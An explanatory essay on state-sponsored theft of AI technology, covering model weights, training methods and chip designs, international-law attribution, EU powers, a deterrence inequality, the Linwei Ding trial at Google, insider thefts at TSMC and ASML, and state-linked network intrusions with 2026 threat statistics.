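# State-sponsored theft of AI technology and how governments try to deter it

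## What is stolen and what makes a theft state-sponsored

State-sponsored theft of AI technology is the covert acquisition of secret AI technology for a foreign state by people whom that state directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. Thieves recruit employees, break into company networks, query models on a huge scale to copy them, and invest in companies to gain access to their technology. Most of this technology legally counts as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. American law has a separate, more serious offence, economic espionage, for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state.

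The motive is mostly to save money. The European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2015) pointed out that a government that steals an innovation can spend the money it saved on something else. The saving is unusually large for AI because a leading model costs a great deal to make and very little to copy.

### What there is to take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set through expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file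 itself, and RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief can then remove the developer's safeguards, with no reputation or regulator to worry about. Because the file runs to terabytes, a transfer is easier to notice and stop.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both models leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders, not because a foreign intelligence service broke in. A rival can also approximate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

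Training methods are the know-how behind a model: how to arrange a network, clean the data, run the training, or cheaply improve the finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A country short of chips can therefore make up part of the shortage with better methods. Methods also leak more easily than weights. Experts at the study's workshop thought some of the most important methods were so compact that one could leak through an overheard phone call.

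But the thief still has to do the training, which takes chips, data and engineers who can carry out the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of the value of good methods, not as a case of theft. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the firm's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

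Whether stolen weights or stolen methods are more valuable depends on the thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen method can improve every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single set of weights. I expect that to be true for a state with its own large data centres and many engineers, but not for a state without them, which could do little with a method except sell it.

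Training data is a relatively weak target for theft. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, so a rival can often get similar material without stealing anything. A developer can keep secret its selection and cleaning of the data, and any data it paid people to write. A thief who took all of that would still have to pay for the whole training run.

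Thieves also target hardware designs. Chip designs tell a manufacturer what to make, and data-centre designs show how to join thousands of chips so that they work as one computer. The American case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned material of this sort. These designs are the hardest stolen material to use, because the thief needs a factory capable of making the chip. The most advanced factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits on silicon, so the know-how behind those machines is also a target. Mäkinen, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, writes in a 2026 briefing that ASML reported the theft of technological information by an employee in China in 2023.

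For Europe, hardware probably matters more than model weights, because few developers of leading models are European, while European firms are unmatched in parts of chipmaking. The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, gives semiconductors and quantum technology as its examples of Dutch knowledge that other countries want, according to *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news outlet.

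### Directed, funded, tolerated

A government directs a theft when its own officers carry it out or when it gives the thieves their orders. German officials claim that Russia directed a 2024 attack on Germany's air-traffic control company. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, the interior ministry's annual report on its domestic intelligence service's findings, describes how they publicly blamed the hacking group APT 28 and summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025. Mäkinen identifies APT 28 as a unit of Russian military intelligence. The Russian embassy in Berlin rejected the accusation.

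State funding can be traced through payments, but it doesn't always involve an order to steal, or even a theft. On 30 September 2026 MI5, the British security service, issued an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 said the institute has very strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security and exists mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's spying. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, some of them on AI, and MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. Beijing has dismissed earlier allegations of Chinese spying as unfounded and fabricated.

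Toleration is the hardest to establish. The German service assumes that the Russian state at least tolerates the pro-Russian activists who attack German websites and control systems. It cannot clearly prove a direct link between the state and Russian ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment). But in some cases the gangs chose victims in line with Russia's political aims, and the service thinks that influence by Russian intelligence, or at least toleration, is probable.

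The distinction determines how a victim's government can reasonably respond. If another government ordered the thefts, it can also stop them, so it makes sense to put pressure on that government. If it only paid for them, the victim's government can cut off the payer. MI5 took this course, and academics who keep working with the institute now risk prosecution. If the other government merely tolerates a gang, it can say, sometimes truthfully, that it does not control the gang. The gang is then the more promising target, and the victim's government can at most demand that the host make arrests.

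International law also treats the three differently. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute a private person's act to a state if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' own acts to the United States. A state that tolerates thieves is responsible at most for its own failure to act. These distinctions matter because a government may take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise break an international obligation, only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. Whether peacetime espionage is a wrongful act is disputed. A government can expel diplomats or refuse visas without establishing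 that a state is responsible for one.

China does not fit these categories well. Mäkinen sees no clear boundary there between the public and private sectors, and Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to support the intelligence services. Beijing could therefore demand a stolen file from a Chinese company. Accusers sometimes treat this legal duty as evidence that Beijing ordered the theft, which it is not.

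### Whom European services name

Governments' lists of the states they blame are short and fairly consistent. The German interior ministry names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, among others, as sources of cyber operations. In April 2026, Simone Smit, director of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, said the Netherlands faced its most serious threat in the service's 80 years, mainly from Russia and China, according to Reuters' *Dutch are facing biggest security threat in decades, intelligence agency says*.

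Not all of these states are after AI. Iranian hackers in Germany mainly pursue exiles and critics of the regime. North Korean hackers target cryptocurrency, as well as high-technology and arms companies. Russia, according to Mäkinen, most wants the products that sanctions deny it. Intelligence services connect China most directly with AI. The AIVD's annual report for 2024, as summarised by CISO Community (2025), a Dutch network of security officers, called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic and knowledge security and listed AI among the technologies it seeks to dominate. China denies such charges. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI tools to collect Chinese trade secrets, as reported in AFP's *China's spy chief warns of national security risks from AI*.

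Allies also spy on each other. Berlin's domestic intelligence service counts Turkey, a NATO member, among the main espionage actors in the city, along with Russia, China and Iran, according to dpa (2026), though this finding concerns espionage in general rather than technology. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies. He said it did so because the companies bribed foreign officials, and he denied that their technology was worth stealing.

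### Who may act in the European Union

No single authority in the EU can respond fully to a theft, because the treaties divide the powers involved. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU's 27 countries therefore each handle catching spies and attribution, which means determining which actor or state is responsible. Germany has had its own attribution procedure since 2021, involving the chancellery and the interior, foreign, defence and justice ministries. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about telephone and internet data, that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

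The Council of the European Union, where the 27 member governments meet, decides on foreign-policy sanctions. Articles 29 and 31 of the Treaty on European Union require the decision to be unanimous, although a government may abstain without blocking it. Once that decision exists, the Council can pass a regulation by qualified majority under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to freeze assets or cut economic ties.

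Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Union exclusive power over trade policy, which under Article 207 includes tariffs, exports, the commercial side of intellectual property and foreign direct investment. The Council usually acts in this field by qualified majority, which for a Commission proposal means at least 55 per cent of the Member States with at least 65 per cent of the population. The Court of Justice ruled in 1995, on exports of goods with military uses, that a security motive does not take a measure out of this field. However, EU legislation leaves it to national authorities to grant most export licences and to decide whether to block a particular foreign takeover.

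If a foreign intelligence service steals designs from a Dutch chip company, the Dutch government can investigate, prosecute and expel diplomats by itself. Any other EU government can block an EU-wide freeze on the culprits' assets by voting against it. The Dutch government cannot raise tariffs, but if the European Commission proposes one, a single member government friendly to the accused state cannot block it.

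### An inequality for deterrence

Governments can discourage theft by making it harder or less rewarding, which is deterrence by denial, or by threatening costs after the act, which is deterrence by punishment. One inequality covers both. A state gains from a theft when

p × V − C − q × S > 0

where p is the chance of success, V the value of what the thieves take, C the cost of the operation, q the chance that someone identifies and punishes the state, and S the size of the penalty. Denial lowers p or V, or raises C. Punishment works through q and S.

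Rearranging shows that S must be at least (p × V − C) / q to deter a theft, so if q falls by half, the penalty has to double. The value of q is probably low. The Dutch military intelligence service believes that the Netherlands detects only a fraction of Chinese operations against it, according to The Record's *China's cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. After a theft is detected, the victim has to report it, and EUISS observed in 2015 that many businesses preferred to play thefts down for fear of retaliation. An intelligence service then has to identify the state behind the theft, and governments have to agree on a penalty. The unanimity rule for EU sanctions lowers q at this last step, even when nobody doubts who did it.

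On these terms, tolerating criminal theft suits a government well. The criminals bear C, and the lack of a link to the state keeps q low, though the state may also receive less of what they steal.

To deter theft, a threatened penalty has to be one that the state does not already suffer. Sanctions over Ukraine have already cut Russia off from much European trade and research, so the threat of more sanctions deters Russia less than it would deter China.

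V is the least settled of the five. It can be very high for weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could erase years of a rival country's lead. V also depends on what the thief already has. A state that cannot get chips gains less from a stolen training method, which is an argument for restricting chip exports as a form of denial. But the same restrictions raise V for chip technology, because a state that can no longer buy a chipmaking machine has more reason to steal the plans. According to Mäkinen, ASML's chief executive has argued that the American restrictions, together with China's drive to build its own chip industry, increased the risk of theft from his company.

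## Theft by employees

An employee who steals AI technology already has access to it and does not have to break in. In the inequality above, p is high and C is low, and if the employee acts on his own initiative, the state that benefits bears none of the cost. He still has to find someone abroad who wants the material, copy it without being detected, and leave.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer at Google, copied confidential files on the company's AI data centres while looking for work and then setting up a business in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge upheld only the theft convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing. The trial made his private messages and computer logs public.

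### A job search in China

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs, the graphics processors that most AI companies rely on, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to internal documents on Google's hardware and the software that controls it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that Google restricted its trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers countered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If the lawyers were right, a foreign recruiter could have approached any of a very large number of insiders.

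The Wire China, a business magazine, reports in its account of the trial that Ding began exchanging messages with a Chinese recruiter, Julian Li, in August 2020. The trial did not show that any spy had approached him. Li introduced him to six companies, without much success. One thought he had too little experience of GPU development, and another worried that he would struggle to adapt outside Google, which builds most of its own tools. In April 2022 Li passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on data security and encryption.

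Ding spoke to Yuan in May 2022 and uploaded the first files on 21 May, before he had a written offer. In June, Yuan formally offered him the job of chief technology officer at a private company, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares.

Intelligence services usually recruit differently. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer from the American aircraft-engine maker GE Aviation to give a paid talk in Nanjing, and later asked him for internal files. Belgium arrested Xu in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021. China called the charges a fabrication. The court had evidence of an intelligence officer, a payment and a request for files, all of which were absent from Ding's case.

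The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, an opinion article, asserts that Beijing puts significant pressure on Chinese technology students abroad, and on their families, to steal secrets, but it gives no example. The article also notes that China strongly denies Dutch accusations of spying on the Netherlands' chip industry.

### What Ding copied

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the record of who wrote the documents and which folder they came from, which Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential material. The software was tracking six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding continued until 2 May 2023 without being noticed.

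Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs itself. These covered the instructions the chips follow, how they access memory and exchange data, and the software that coordinates them. Two covered the machines Google builds around the GPUs it buys and the software that manages those GPUs. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together the files described how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but none of the categories covered model weights.

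News reports put the size of the theft at from 500 files to 14,000 pages because prosecutors raised their count over time and the count at trial was also given in pages. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors counted more than 500 files in Ding's personal account. A year later they counted more than 1,000 in the same account over the same period. The second figure replaces the first, although Mint still gave 500 when it reported the sentence in September 2026. At trial the count was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

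Prosecutors alleged that only 105 of those documents, about one in twelve, contained trade secrets. The Wire China puts their length at 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the 14,000 total. That is consistent with the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Argentine news site Infobae, citing Reuters, mistakenly reported the 105 documents as 105 pages.

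The two sides disagreed about how useful the files were. Prosecution experts said they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Both could be right, since documents can save years of design work without containing enough detail to build from.

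### Departure and use

For about a year Ding worked for Google while also building a career in China. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. He left Rongshu in late April and by the end of May was acting as chief executive of his own venture, Zhisuan ("smart computing"), which he incorporated that October. Zhisuan proposed to sell a cluster management system, software that distributes work among thousands of chips. The design of Google's cluster management system was one of the four trade secrets in the 2024 indictment.

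The money came from MiraclePlus, a private Chinese start-up programme founded by Lu Qi, a former head of Microsoft's search engine. Its standard terms were $300,000 for seven per cent of the company, and Ding signed on 20 November 2023. Four days later he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, claiming on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms on this scale. According to prosecutors, he had got into the programme with a demonstration video of technology Google had built and a reference from a fake email account in a Google vice-president's name.

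Google's security team missed Ding's earlier uploads but noticed when he uploaded 66 more files from China on 2 December. When an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, at Ding's request, an intern was scanning his badge at the office so that he seemed to be in California. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the Justice Department, and resigned.

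He was stopped because an outside tip about the Beijing pitch reached Google in late December. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The trial did not prove that the stolen files were used abroad, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that they relied on timing, arguing that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. The defence said that the files were personal notes and that he had never used them, transferred them or tried to sell them. His lawyers say Zhisuan is now defunct. China may have gained nothing from the theft, but that was largely luck, since Ding already had the files on his own computer and had a plane ticket.

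### Where state money enters

Chinese talent programmes are government schemes, some run by cities or districts, that offer people working abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space to bring their expertise to China. American prosecutors describe them as a way of paying for the transfer of foreign research. Recruiting talent is not in itself improper, and the EU has courted foreign scientists since 2025 under the slogan "Choose Europe". A programme becomes a channel for theft when applicants can improve their chances by offering secrets that belong to someone else and the officials choosing among them don't ask where the technology came from.

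Ding applied to a programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district around early December 2023. He wrote that he planned to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. In his pitch to investors, he cited the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI, which calls for high-performance computing.

Local government and state companies were the other likely backers. In early November 2023 Ding told Lu Qi that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) alongside others if Lu took part in some form. The next day Ding met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed an agreement with a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for public research projects, and it listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a research institute of China Mobile as prospective customers.

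However, Ding had clearly secured money only from private sources, through the salary offered by Rongshu and the investment from MiraclePlus. With the state, he had only applications, conditional promises and hoped-for customers. His dealings with state bodies date from September to December 2023, months after the last upload for which prosecutors charged him, in April.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because of that gap. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from May 2022 to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese state. Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023, in Chhabria's words, Ding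 had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that Beijing was behind it. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

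A theft can be state-sponsored if a government directs it, pays for it or tolerates it. No government directed this one, and payment had only been promised, but it is harder to rule out that officials tolerated it. A Zhisuan slide offered to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, so officials who saw the pitch had reason to wonder whether the technology was stolen. They could also have read the slide as an engineer boasting about his experience, which he was free to sell.

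This arrangement suits a government that wants foreign technology. The government announces what it wants and rewards those who bring it, while the thieves volunteer and take most of the legal risk. The victim's government has no foreign officer to expel and no order to protest, but it can still target the rewards. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network.

### Thefts from chipmakers

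Chip companies also lose secrets through employees, sometimes with no foreign state involved. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, lost secrets to one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. Between late 2023 and mid-2025 he repeatedly asked two former colleagues for information about the equipment that etches circuit patterns into silicon in TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometre, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Prosecutors alleged that Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its machines and win TSMC's orders. Chen had left TSMC before the theft started, so cancelling a former employee's access gives little protection if his friends at the company still have theirs.

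TSMC noticed irregularities and filed a complaint in July 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and gave the Tokyo Electron subsidiary a suspended fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), according to Taiwan News. Tokyo Electron had dismissed Chen and said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the information had reached outsiders. The court attributed his conduct to a wish to do well in his job, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). It still convicted him under the National Security Act because Taiwan protects certain chip technologies as national assets regardless of who takes them.

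In ASML's largest known loss from theft, engineers left its Silicon Valley subsidiary to build up a rival, XTAL, with stolen source code for software that adjusts the patterns ASML's machines print. A jury found against XTAL in 2018, and the court awarded ASML $845 million the next year. When a Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government, ASML denied that there was a national conspiracy. It blamed a handful of its own employees who wanted to enrich themselves, and said they had meant to sell to a customer in South Korea.

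But XTAL had a sister company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan. In 2021 China's industry ministry named Dongfang one of its "little giants", small technology firms that the state favours. ASML warned in early 2022 that Dongfang might be selling products that infringed ASML's intellectual property rights, which Dongfang denied. As with Ding, the visible state support came after the theft and does not show that the state ordered it.

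In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to someone in Russia. The court said the information could strengthen Russia's military and strategic capabilities. He had broken EU sanctions, which forbid giving anyone in Russia this kind of technical help, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the Russian state had asked for it. This makes it much easier to convict people under sanctions law than under espionage law in cases involving Russia. The EU has no comparable ban for China.

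Court cases probably understate how often states direct such thefts. Ding gave himself away by advertising. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other thieves behave in similar ways but "not quite as blatantly". An employee who quietly serves an intelligence officer leaves less evidence for an employer to find, and a government that finds him may prefer to watch him or recruit him as a double agent than to prosecute him.

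### What an employee can carry in memory

In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library, and whether he would tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential once they had left the job.

Trade secret law also covers information that an employee has memorised, so someone who recites a confidential design to a competitor can be as liable as someone who hands over a file. But the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets does not allow employers to limit the use of experience and skills that employees honestly acquired in their normal work. Courts have to decide case by case whether an employee used those skills or a remembered secret, usually with no copied file as evidence.

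How much a departing employee can remember depends on what he worked on. Nobody can memorise model weights or 2,425 pages of chip specifications, although an engineer will remember the main design choices for a chip and, just as usefully, which attempts failed. Ding's experience suggests that such knowledge is not enough for hardware. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down his and Yuan's pitch in April 2023 because it wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation, and his files contained that sort of detail. Training methods are far easier to remember, and an employee can take the most compact ones in his head without leaving a trace in any log.

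The remaining safeguard is to restrict where employees work after they leave. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. Taiwan's courts barred him from working there until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, whose main shareholders include state-backed funds.

California, where Ding worked, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Germany does, for up to two years, if the employer pays the departing employee at least half his former salary. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, better methods would halve the computing power needed three times in those two years, before he could use what he remembered at a competitor. However, a German court can do little to an engineer who has already moved to Shanghai.

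## Break-ins to company networks

Hackers can steal from a company without recruiting anyone inside it. Each attempt is less likely to succeed than a theft by an employee, but hackers can try hundreds of companies at once, from a country that will not extradite them. Mäkinen cites an American survey of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, in which almost half the cases involved hacking.

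### Services, contractors and buyers

Russia's intelligence services do much of their hacking themselves. Mäkinen names two units of the GRU, the military intelligence agency, and one group in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service. Since 2022, European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian officers who spied under diplomatic cover, and Russia has turned more to hacking.

China's services have their own hackers but also hire private companies to look for software flaws, write malware and break into networks. The best inside view of this market came in February 2024, when someone posted more than 500 internal files of the Shanghai contractor i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and staff chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak. Most of i-Soon's customers were provincial and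 city offices of the police and of the Ministry of State Security. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found that i-Soon had earned about $55,000 from data from Vietnam's economy ministry. China's foreign ministry responded to the leak by saying that China opposes all cyberattacks.

In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks at a government office's request, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. They also alleged that it sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 police and state security bureaus, and that it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. China has dismissed American hacking indictments as fabrications or smears.

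Some hackers break into company networks on a state's orders, while others do so on speculation and the state pays them afterwards. Hackers working on speculation bear the risk themselves, and investigators have no order to find, as in Ding's case. But if a contractor carries out the break-in, the victim's government can prosecute a named company or, in the EU's case, sanction it.

However, i-Soon's known victims were mostly governments, telephone companies, news organisations and critics of Beijing. The files are good evidence of how the market works, but they do little to show that it deals in AI. A second indictment, which prosecutors announced the same day, is more relevant because it accused Yin Kecheng of breaking into American technology companies and defence contractors, among others, and Zhou Shuai of selling what Yin stole, partly through i-Soon. According to the prosecutors, only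 some of the buyers had links to the Chinese government or military. A broker of this kind could sell directly to a company that wants the technology.

There is less evidence that intelligence services hand stolen files to companies. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors alleged that a state-owned company had hired the officers' unit to build a secret database of intelligence on the steel industry. In 2018 prosecutors charged officers from the same provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security as Xu Yanjun, the officer who targeted GE Aviation. They and their hackers allegedly sought data on a jet engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time, which gave it a motive to use the files, but the charges did not trace any of them to its engineers.

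The United States has also broken into a foreign technology company. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, showed in 2014 that the agency had entered Huawei's servers and obtained source code, the human-readable text of its programs. The White House replied that it does not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. American officials therefore object mainly to governments passing stolen information to companies, which is the hardest step to prove.

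Skilled hackers are also becoming more common. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that the AI developer Anthropic disrupted, including a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates that produced tools for exploiting software flaws. If lone criminals can now match state hackers, as the article suggests, a skilful attack is now only weak evidence that a state was behind it, which lowers q, the chance that someone identifies and punishes the state.

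### From entry to removal

Most intrusions follow the same course. The hackers get in through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in internet-facing software. They make sure they can return, collect more passwords until they have administrator rights, search for what they want and send it out. The victim can stop them at any stage, but for very large files the last stage is the most promising, because limits on outgoing data can block the transfer.

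In June 2026, Google's investigators reported that a group they call UNC6508, which they link to China, had broken into North American institutions that carry out medical, military and AI research. *A hidden hand in the research lab*, by RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how the group broke into a medical university. The group entered through servers used to collect research data, recorded the usernames and passwords that staff typed there, and reached an administrator's account. It then had emails of interest copied to an outside inbox.

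The group was in the university's network from September 2023 to November 2025. Paganini (2026), in *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, sees this as a sign more of how little the defenders could see than of the hackers' skill. Google had "high confidence" that UNC6508 was responsible, but that does not settle whether Beijing gave the order. A Google engineer told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that the group was after medical research, American defence strategy and advanced technology such as uncrewed vehicles.

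Hackers often enter through a supplier because one break-in can give them access to many companies. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into firms that run computer systems for other companies, allegedly while working with China's Ministry of State Security. The firms' clients were in at least 12 countries, including Finland, France, Germany and Sweden. China called the accusation a fabrication.

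Software updates offer the same advantage. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers tampered with an update from the American software company SolarWinds. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with a co-author of RAND's study of weights, this created hidden entrances in 18,000 organisations, and the hackers exploited more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the European Parliament. The United States blamed the SVR, which denied responsibility.

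Much modern software also contains free components maintained by volunteers. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that North Korean hackers compromised one called Axios, which programmers download about 100 million times a week. AI developers may be more exposed to such attacks than most. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google thinks programmers probably check outside components less carefully because AI assistants have sped up their work so much.

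Cloud hosts are attractive targets because many developers train and run their models on rented computers, where a thief may find the weights without entering the developer's offices. State-linked intrusions into cloud systems rose by 266 per cent in 2025, according to CrowdStrike figures in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The increase may have started from a small number, so it is better evidence of new interest than of a large volume of attacks.

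The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had access to the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP for more than two years, until early 2020. The hackers had logged in with employees' account details leaked from other websites, and they copied chip designs. NXP acknowledged the break-in but said it had suffered no material damage.

### What the 2026 figures measure

In June 2026 CrowdStrike attributed 58.5 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms to groups linked to China, 22 per cent to North Korea, 14.6 per cent to Iran and 4.9 per cent to Russia, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. The figures cover April 2025 to March 2026 and include intrusions against makers of hardware, software and semiconductors as well as IT services and consulting firms. CrowdStrike calls the groups linked to China "China-nexus", a term that does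 not specify whether Beijing directed, paid or tolerated them. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China fights hacking in accordance with the law, and rejected "vilification and smears".

The split leaves out the busiest state-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. Its members are North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies in North America, Europe and Asia. It accounted for 47 per cent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which a person rather than an automatic program operates inside the network. CrowdStrike excluded the group because its volume would have skewed the data. Including it would reduce China's share to about 31 per cent if the two percentages counted the same kind of incident, which is not certain. The exclusion makes sense for a measure of espionage, because CrowdStrike thinks the North Koreans mainly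 want money for the regime, but the FBI has warned that they also take proprietary data.

The split may be based on a small number of intrusions. CrowdStrike announced no total, but the four shares are exactly what 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41 would produce. Some larger totals would also fit. If the total was 41, detecting five more Russian intrusions would have tripled Russia's share.

CrowdStrike did not count thefts of AI. It headed its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but in a blog post on the same research it described AI capabilities only as "likely" to be a valuable target. One of the five Chinese groups it named mostly targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Criminals seeking money carried out 65 per cent of the interactive intrusions against technology firms.

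The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says that Google's investigators had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models during 2025 by the state hacking groups they track. In September they reported that spies and extortionists had increasingly targeted AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. CNN quotes them as naming model weights and cloud computing quotas among the valuable targets.

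The victims were often companies and institutions that use AI, not leading AI developers. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the cases. Attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, and took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Both groups threatened their victims or tried to extort money, and Mitchell links neither group to a state. The espionage example in Google's report was UNC6508.

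Intruders also steal computing power. In one case Mitchell describes, they entered a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for a larger allowance of graphics processors. Google did not attribute this to a state either, though the method would clearly be useful to a government short of chips.

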